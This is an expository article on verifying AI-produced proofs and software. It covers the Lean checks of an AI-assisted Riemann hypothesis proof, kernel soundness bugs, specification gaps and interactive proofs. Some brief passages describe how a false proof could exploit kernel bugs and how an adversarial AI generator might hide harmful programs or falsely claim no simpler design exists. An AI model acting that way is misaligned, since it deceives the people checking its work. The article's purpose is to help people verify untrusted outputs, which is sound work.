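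Compiling took much longer than checking the exported proof. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the original code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. During compilation, Lean has to run the tactics and build the complete proof, whereas nanoda and con-leche started from the finished proof, exported as a 62-gigabyte file. Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory for checking it. Because the file contains only data, hidden code in the original files could not interfere with these checks.

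Sutherland also listed the axioms, which are the statements that the proof assumes without proving them. The five theorems use only Lean's three standard ones:

- Two statements that each imply the other are equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any non-empty type.
- When Lean forms a new type by treating related objects as the same, those objects really are equal in the new type.

An incomplete proof would show up in this list, because Lean records a gap as an extra axiom. So would a proof that relies on the output of a compiled program, which means also trusting Lean's compiler. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the risk in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), using a bug in a function that splits text to make Lean display a nonsensical proof as checked, although the kernel itself was sound. The bug affected all stable versions up to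 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code, but the axiom list shows that Alpöge's proof doesn't rely on compiled programs.

On 21 November Lean's developers and users jointly certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and that two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in it exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks on the university's servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that nanoda checked all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) on which the five theorems depend and found no errors.

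### The 76,000-line version

Volunteers tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8% of the proof, and that the volunteers' reduced version never compiled. Most of the code built tools that the final argument needed, including established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the code.

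On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A more readable edition, with documentation, has about 300,000. The new code compiles in one to two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled.

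The theorem statements were identical to the original ones, so checking the new proof from scratch was enough, and nobody had to trust that Sernau's team and Claude had rewritten it faithfully. Rubinstein reported on 26 November that the compact edition had passed, with all 794 files compiling and the five theorems again using only the three standard axioms.

Rubinstein then ran Comparator, a tool that confirms that a proof establishes the given statements and passes the proof to several kernels. Six kernels accepted it: Lean's default kernel, a stricter "paranoid" version of it, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The run took five hours. Nanoda had checked the original proof in less than half an hour, but it could use 80 threads, while Lean's own kernels use only one. Rubinstein's servers did not allow Comparator's sandbox, which isolates the code being checked from the rest of the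 machine. Sutherland ran the same check with the sandbox on and got the same result.

### What mathematicians still cannot follow

The checks established that the Riemann hypothesis is true but did not show mathematicians why. Only one of the original files contained any comments. Torres reports that Terence Tao placed the proof at the least digested end of a range that starts with human-readable proofs, and that Scott Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years.

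A long proof by a human can have the opposite problem, where people can study the argument but nobody has checked every step. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft, but nobody had checked all of it. Torres reports that within hours of the draft's release, readers had told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

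The general plan of Alpöge's proof is now fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps:

1. The estimate concerns weighted sums over primes, after subtracting their expected size. For any small ε, certain combinations of these sums stay below x^(½+9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as you like.
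2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would push the sums above this bound, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros that Riemann's conjecture concerns come in pairs, symmetric about the line with real part ½. One to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so all of them lie on the line.

The difficulty is in proving the estimate, which draws on several advanced parts of number theory.

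Rubinstein is writing an exposition in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the zeta function. The first draft, of 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The exposition deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two further estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, and Rubinstein says that the draft proves none of them outright. A reader can therefore see how the Riemann hypothesis would follow from these thirteen statements, but still has to rely on the Lean code for the statements themselves.

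Jay estimates that a readable version of the compact proof might take fewer than 1,300 pages. This assumes the same ratio of text to code as in the original, where 14.7 million lines corresponded to 250,000 pages. Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to be as short as possible, so each line probably contains more mathematics and would need more explanation.

Any readable version will also need to be checked separately. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A mistake in an exposition of Alpöge's proof could likewise go unnoticed even though the Lean code is correct.

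### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

All this assumes that the kernels are sound, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. The proof was about the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

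The disproof exploited a bug that let Lean prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the disproof was no evidence about whether the conjecture is true. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug, now known as #14576. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

The bug concerned inductive types, which Lean's users define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Some definitions are nested, such as that of a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates nested definitions into a simpler form before checking them. De Moura explains that the translation could drop an argument that the definition never used, so the kernel did not check that argument's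 type. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the error, so only a program that passed its definition directly to the kernel could exploit the bug.

Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still bypass the interface, for example by writing a compiled file directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

Other proof assistants keep more of this work outside the kernel. In HOL Light, untrusted code builds inductive types from simpler ones and proves their properties, so an error in that code should make the construction fail. Even a small kernel doesn't guarantee soundness. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which discusses the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

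### Other kernel bugs in 2026

AI models have made such bugs easier to find. According to Lean's release note for version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found another in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator was not vulnerable to it. To exploit the bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed everything it found, and nanoda had none of these bugs. At least one of them was serious. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) list a soundness bug that affected Comparator users who did not also run an external checker. In September, Lean 4.34.0 (2026) fixed three more soundness problems that AI-driven testing had found.

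Rocq had similar trouble. In 2026 researchers used Claude to find seven bugs in its kernel. Some flaws in the kernel involve its guard checker, which makes sure that recursive functions always stop. In a system where programs serve as proofs, a function that calls itself forever is like an argument that assumes its own conclusion. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes one such flaw and credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding it. When several functions called one another, the guard checker examined only each function's calls to itself, so it could miss an input that grew as one function called another. Version 9.2.0, released in March 2026, is not affected.

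Rocq has a command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem, like the axiom check on Alpöge's proof. A VulnCheck advisory describes how a dependency can switch off one of the kernel's safety checks without this command reporting it. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the resulting file, and Rocq's developers rate the risk as moderate for users who do not run coqchk. Another VulnCheck advisory describes a case in which the kernel's record of whether that safety check is on becomes wrong. The assumptions command misses this too, and the advisory lists no fix.

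These bugs show that a determined person with a strong AI model can sometimes get a false theorem past a kernel. There is less evidence that AI models do this on their own. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

### When independent kernels help

A second kernel helps because a false proof has to get past both. If each kernel wrongly accepted one in a thousand false proofs, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. If the kernels disagree, at least one has a bug or lacks a feature. Lean's developers run a public site, the Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit a kernel. A Lean (2026) talk in June presented it as a way to expose bugs that no single kernel would catch, and by December the site had 36 checkers.

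The calculation fails if someone designs a proof to exploit different bugs at once. That is how the Collatz disproof got past nanoda, which did not have bug #14576. Nanoda had a different bug, which was that it failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in a place that Lean's kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Lean's release note for version 4.32.2 (2026) therefore urges users who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

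Kernels can also share a bug because one copies another. Lean4lean had bug #14576 too, because its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel. The six kernels that accepted the short Riemann proof therefore don't provide six independent checks. Two are versions of Lean's own kernel, and lean4lean copied part of that kernel's design. Nanoda's acceptance adds more evidence, because its developer wrote it separately and it had neither bug #14576 nor any of the bugs that Selsam found.

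By November, Lean's developers had fixed the bugs from the summer, and the exported file let people check Alpöge's proof with newer software than the version that had compiled it. A false proof could have passed only if several current checkers had undiscovered bugs and the proof exploited all of them. This is much less likely than the proof being correct, especially since con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs of their own soundness.

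More kernels would not help if Lean's logic itself were inconsistent, because every kernel that implemented it correctly could accept a proof of a contradiction. Lean uses a type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions, whereas most mathematicians use set theory as their foundation. In assessing Lean's reliability, Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate each kind of theory into the other. Translating the type theory into set theory requires extra axioms, which assert that certain very large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore also be a contradiction in set theory with those axioms, which set theorists have studied for decades without finding one. Werner's result applies to a particular dialect of the calculus, and it cannot rule out mistakes in a kernel's code.

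## Checking that the right statement was proved

Even a kernel with no bugs confirms only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician or programmer intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean cannot check this.

A checker can only compare formal objects, such as a proof with a statement or a program with a specification, so even a better checker could not check whether a statement matches an intention that nobody has formalized. You could write your intention as a second formal statement and have Lean check a proof that the two are equivalent. This may expose a mistake in one of them, but you would still have to decide whether the second statement is what you meant.

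### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's four questions on Xena about AI-generated Lean code separate this problem from those that computers can largely handle:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? Someone has to read both.
2. Does the code compile? A computer can settle this, but it may have to be a big one. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the company gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
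3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? Comparator can check this.
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Running other kernels is the main protection.

Comparator addresses the third question by reading the theorem's statement from one file, called the challenge, and the proof from another. Users also list the axioms they permit, according to its page on Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages. If people write or review the challenge file themselves, the AI that wrote the proof cannot substitute an easier theorem. But Comparator treats the challenge file as trusted, so the first question remains.

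Buzzard illustrates the first question with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation, they state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean compiles it without error.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, because a sound kernel rejects every proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone means to exclude zero with the condition abc > 0 but types abc < 0. No natural numbers satisfy that condition, so the theorem is trivially true, and every kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

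### Statements that are long or prove less than the paper

A Lean expert can spot the error in Buzzard's example at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard said that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, with no proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

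Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker but still true, so the proof can't rule out that kind of mistake.

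Sometimes the formal statement is correct but not the theorem people care about. About 290 of the results OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were complete.

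Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still had not been checked against all four questions, although he had no reason to expect failures. Most readers will have to rely on someone else's reading. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

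The papers on OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also claim more than the code proves. The conjecture was that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists. That is enough to refute the conjecture, but the six papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

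AI models can help compare formal statements with the English claims made about them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how an AI-written website checked its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. All six kernels accepted every file. AI agents then compared the site's sentences with the Lean statements, and the site corrected thirteen sentences that overstated what the files prove. No kernel could have found these errors, because they were in the English text. But anyone who relies on such a comparison has to trust that the agents read both the sentences and the Lean statements correctly.

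### The verified version of zlib

Software has the same problem, with the added difficulty that a program also has to run on a real machine. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean.
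2. The Lean version passed the library's existing tests.
3. Claude stated and proved theorems about the code.
4. Claude began work on a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the first. This was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

The main theorem is that for every input d of less than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte) and every compression level k,

decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

The theorem does not cover inputs above the size limit. De Moura explains that the limit exists because Claude's proof needed a cap on the number of steps, and that a human engineer would probably remove the limit.

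This theorem also doesn't require any compression, since it would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. It doesn't require the output to be in zlib's format either, so other programs might be unable to read it. The tests in step 2 check both points, but only for the examples they contain. For an earlier verified program for Deflate, the compression format at the core of zlib, Senjak (2018) formalized the published standard itself and also proved that decompression reverses compression.

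De Moura argues that a system can learn to pass any fixed set of tests but cannot game a proof, because a proof covers every input. That is right for the stated property, but if the property is too weak, a generator can satisfy it with a useless program, just as it can pass a weak set of tests with one.

### The heap overflow in Lean's runtime

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 experiment in which a researcher had Claude look for bugs in lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs to see whether it crashes. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, but found two bugs outside the part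 that the proofs covered.

One was a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The faulty code was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that handles memory and files for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. On a 64-bit machine, this sum starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the true sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, then tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by giving a false size in its header.

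The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code did not compare the size in the header with the actual size of the file, so a false size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

Neither bug contradicts the theorem about decompression. The theorem concerns functions in Lean's logic, where a program never runs out of memory. It also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, while people often open files from strangers. Lean's developers fixed the overflow on 14 April, and a request that would have triggered it now causes an out-of-memory error (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.29.1*, 2026). De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the runtime remains in the trusted base, even for the formally verified kernel con-leche.

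The proofs still made a large difference. The post compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

### Is a specification as hard to write as the program?

One objection is that a full specification can take as much work as the program, even when the goal can be stated precisely. A full specification of an archive reader, for example, would have to define what happens if a size is false, a file is damaged or the disk is full. Someone who has worked all this out has already done much of the programming. The specification is also part of the trusted base, so a long one undermines the argument for checking, which depends on the trusted part being simple.

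The best-known figures on verification effort cover proofs, not specifications. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. AI models have since made proofs much easier to produce, so the specification is now a larger share of the human work.

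A specification can be much shorter than the program because it does not have to describe how to get the answer. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input does. These conditions are the same for a simple sorting method and a highly optimized one.

A slow but obvious program can also serve as the specification for a fast one. In the March 2026 talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) showed a three-line function that applies an operation to every value in a tree. An AI model wrote a more elaborate version and a proof that the two always give the same result, 70 lines in all. The objection is literally correct here, since the specification was a complete program, but that program was the easy one to write. This approach doesn't help when even the simplest correct program is long.

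People can also spread the work over many proofs by reusing specifications. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, use shared libraries of cryptographic specifications as the targets for proofs about production code. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* presents a tool that generates specifications automatically. Given a program in Rocq, the tool produces the theorem that any correct Lean translation must satisfy. Users have to trust the tool, and a faithful translation will reproduce any bug in the original program.

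De Moura accepts that a person still has to read the specification and confirm that it matches what they meant. This is realistic for a three-line specification, but much less so for the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups, unless the definitions come from a library that experts have already reviewed.

Tests on examples can catch some of the errors that readers miss. Trying small numbers, including 0, in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem exposes the mistake at once. ImperialViolet shows how tests and general properties can work together in a Lean program for Zstandard, another compression format. To decode a file, the program builds a table in which each row gives a symbol, a number of bits to read and a range of rows that can come next. The published standard includes three sample tables to test against. AI models also proved, in about 20 minutes, that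 every table the program builds has four properties:

- It has the right number of rows.
- Each symbol has the right number of rows for its probability.
- Every step leads to a row that exists.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next row, exactly one of the symbol's rows can lead there.

These properties apply to all inputs, but they don't determine the table. If the rows were reversed, all four properties would still hold, but the program would misread real files. The three samples would expose this error. A program could also reproduce the three samples and get every other table wrong, but the four properties make that much harder.

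### When an AI model writes the acceptance standard

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that writing the specification or the tests is itself a generation task, and that AI models do much worse at it than at judging individual answers.

In one experiment, each of 240 items had 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". Models judged the words one at a time in one task and listed all the words that fit the rule in the other. The F1 score is 1 for a perfect set and falls with wrong inclusions and omissions. The largest model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing. Both tasks used the same rule and words, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

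Another experiment used 164 programming problems and 2,464 candidate solutions, of which 1,560 were correct. Four Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.74 and 0.90 when they judged solutions directly. When they wrote tests from the problem descriptions, the tests rejected 94–98% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19–42% of the correct ones. Tests that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote without reasoning did little better, accepting 36% and 44% of the correct solutions. For one model examined more closely, 70% of the test suites ran properly but rejected a known correct solution because the model got an expected output wrong or invented a requirement.

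These tests are fairly sound but very incomplete as checkers. Rejecting correct answers is safer than accepting wrong ones, but it still matters if developers use such a standard to train other models. Training with a model-written answer key instead of a complete one lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on a task with an exact rule.

Omissions are also harder to find in review. A reviewer can question each word on a list, but to notice that a word is missing, the reviewer has to think of it. Chen and colleagues tested this with 240 lists of synonyms. They gave models each list in its original form, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words removed:

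| Reviewer | Added words caught | Missing words restored | Unneeded additions per original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more missing words partly because it suggested additions of all kinds. Some of these additions may have been real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the exact-rule task and showed it all the candidate words. It restored 64% of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that needed none. Allowing for these false alarms, the evidence that it could detect omissions at all was inconclusive.

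Most of these results come from models that had to answer immediately. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 listed words almost as well as it judged them. The difference also disappeared when the smaller models could write the rule as a short program instead of listing the words, with scores of at least 0.98. This is encouraging for formal specifications, which are rules rather than lists. But the models were given the rule and only had to restate it. Turning an ordinary description into precise requirements is closer to writing the tests, where reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 a good deal but did not help GPT-5.1.

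Chen and colleagues discarded every test suite that rejected a known correct solution. For the Qwen2.5 models, this cut the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected from 58–81% to about 5% or less, but only 20–39% of the suites survived. They repaired many of the discarded suites by running the known solution and replacing the wrong expected outputs with its results. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired tests still caught about 95% of wrong solutions. Both methods need a known correct solution, and people may want the tests in order to find one.

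## Tasks with no short certificate, and what interactive proofs can recover

Someone can write a perfect specification and still have no practical way to check that an answer meets it. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has used this point to challenge the intuition that checking is generally easier than finding. People often base that intuition on P versus NP, but NP contains only problems whose yes-answers are easy to check. Wentworth argues that P versus NP therefore supports the intuition only for problems where checking is easy.

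### Wentworth's halting example

Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program halts.

The proof goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose a program H could always decide correctly whether a program halts on a given input. Then you could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when run on its own text. D loops forever if H predicts halting, and stops if H predicts looping. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such program can exist.

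If a program halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate. A checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped, although the number may be astronomically large even for a short program. No sound checker has a certificate for every program that never halts, however long the certificates may be. If one did, you could decide whether any program halts by running it while trying every possible certificate in turn. Eventually, either the program would stop or the checker would accept a certificate.

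Wentworth's critics replied that users don't have to judge every program. They can reject any program they cannot confirm and ask for another. For example, a checker could accept only programs with no loops or recursive calls, since such programs obviously halt. A more useful checker would also accept loops that come with a proof that they end. Both checkers are sound but incomplete, since they reject some programs that halt. Rocq's guard checker also rejects some recursive functions that would stop.

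Another reply is that a user has only one program to check at a time. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a particular program may still have an easy proof that it halts. Its author probably knows why it halts and can supply that reason as a certificate. Likewise, someone who sees only the product of two large primes may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but whoever multiplied them can supply both.

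These replies hold even against an adversarial generator, as long as the checker is sound, because soundness covers programs written to deceive. They are weaker when the checker is a person who accepts whatever looks obviously right, because an adversarial generator can search for harmful programs that look harmless. Programmers have held contests for writing C code of this kind.

Asking for another answer also fails when every useful answer is too complicated to check. A user who needs a secure operating system can't use a trivial program instead, even if it's easy to check. A dishonest generator could also falsely claim that no simpler design exists, and the user might have no way to check that claim.

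### Claims that nothing exists

One of Wentworth's critics looked at some of the deceptive C programs and found the tricks fairly easy to recognize once someone pointed them out. A security flaw is often easy to confirm if you have an input that triggers it. Confirming that a program has no flaws is much harder, because that is a claim about every input. Fixing each flaw an AI model finds does not show that the program has none, since there may be others.

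Many important claims have this form:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No assignment satisfies this formula | A satisfying assignment |
| No input of up to 1,000 bits crashes this program within a million steps | An input that crashes it |
| No delivery route is shorter than this one | A shorter route |

Questions like these belong to coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose no-answers have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. A single counterexample is enough to show that a claim in the table is false, but there may be no short certificate that a true claim is true.

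Some true claims of this kind do have short certificates. Suppose a bakery earns 3 euros per cake and 2 per loaf, and can bake at most 4 items, including at most 2 cakes. If it bakes x cakes and y loaves, then x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2. Baking two of each earns 10 euros. Doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, which shows that no plan earns more. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate. Every problem with linear constraints and an optimal plan has multipliers like these if fractional amounts are allowed, but it may not have them if the amounts must be whole numbers.

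Nobody has found short certificates for every unsatisfiable formula. Some proof system has them if and only if NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Proving NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP. A polynomial-time program that answers a question can also answer its opposite by swapping yes and no, so if P = NP, then NP = coNP.

SAT solvers can prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, but the proofs may be very long. One standard method, resolution, combines a clause that contains a variable with a clause that contains its negation. From "a or b" and "a or not-b" it derives "a", because a must be true whichever value b has. From "not-a or c" and "not-a or not-c" it derives "not-a". Combining "a" with "not-a" leaves an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, so the four original clauses cannot all be true.

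That refutation takes three steps, but some formulas need exponentially many. In 1985 Armin Haken proved this for formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole, although a person can see at once that this is impossible. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker whose running time is polynomial in the length of the formula would not have time to read such a refutation.

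### Checking a sum with random challenges

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a certificate in NP to a proof in a book. The reader can check the proof but can't ask the author questions. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff studied what becomes possible if the checker can ask questions. In an interactive proof, the checker sends random challenges to an untrusted prover and then accepts or rejects. An honest prover can convince the checker of every true claim. If the claim is false, any prover, however powerful, has only a small chance of convincing the checker.

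The sum-check protocol shows how random challenges can replace a long calculation. Take the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + 2x₂.

The prover claims that the values of g at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) add up to 7. They are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so this is true. All arithmetic is modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The protocol has five steps:

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up the values for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and sends the result, 3X + 2.
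2. The checker puts in X = 0 and X = 1. This gives 2 + 5 = 7, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and computes 3·10 + 2 = 32.
3. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 32. It sends g with the first variable set to 10, which is 10 + 12Y.
4. The checker puts in Y = 0 and Y = 1. This gives 10 + 22 = 32, as required. It picks another random number, say 7, and computes 10 + 12·7 = 94.
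5. The checker calculates g(10, 7) for itself. This is 10 + 70 + 14 = 94, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 8. It could not have sent 3X + 2, whose values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 7, but it might have sent 4X + 2, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at X = 0. The challenge 10 gives 42 instead of the correct 32, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It could send 10 + 22Y, which passes the next test because 10 + 32 = 42. The challenge 7 then gives 164, which is 63 modulo 101, but g(10, 7) is 94, so the checker rejects.

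In each round, a cheating prover escapes only if the challenge is the one point where the false line and the true one agree. The chance of this is at most 1/101 per round, so at most 2/101, or about 2%, over both rounds. In general, the chance of cheating successfully is at most nd/p for n variables, where d is the highest power of any variable and p is the prime used in place of 101.

The challenges must be unpredictable. If the prover knew that the first one would be 10, it could send 88X + 61. Modulo 101, this gives the false total of 8 and the correct value of 32 at X = 10, so the prover could answer honestly from then on. The checker's source of random numbers is therefore part of the trusted base. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalizes the protocol in Isabelle.

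With two variables, the checker might as well add up the four values itself. With 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, but the protocol has only 100 rounds and the checker evaluates the polynomial once.

### From sums to unsatisfiable formulas and PSPACE

Sum-check can confirm that a formula has no satisfying assignment. The prover and verifier turn the formula into a polynomial in which 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not-a" becomes 1 − a, "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and "and" becomes multiplication. The polynomial is 1 for every satisfying assignment and 0 for every other one. Adding up its values therefore counts the satisfying assignments, and the prover must show that this total is 0. The prime p must be greater than 2^n, because otherwise a nonzero total could be a multiple of p and look like 0.

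For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, each variable in the corresponding polynomial is raised to at most the 430th power. A cheating prover's chance of fooling the checker is at most 43,000/2^100, which is less than 1 in 10^25. The checker can therefore be nearly certain of a universal claim that may have no short certificate.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts how Adi Shamir extended this approach in 1992 to every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP, and questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Conversely, every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, so Shamir's theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE.

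The theorem sets no limit on the prover's work. In the protocol for unsatisfiable formulas, the prover essentially has to compute the formula's value for every assignment. With 100 variables, no computer could do this, even though the checker's part is still easy.

In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a protocol whose prover is practical, at least in theory, for many computations that are already feasible. According to *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024), the computation must be doable by a polynomial-size circuit with a very regular structure and few layers, at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the length of the input. The prover then runs in polynomial time, and the checker's time is nearly proportional to n. The checker starts with the claimed output and uses sum-check to replace each claim about one layer with a claim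 about the layer below, until it reaches the input, which it can read for itself.

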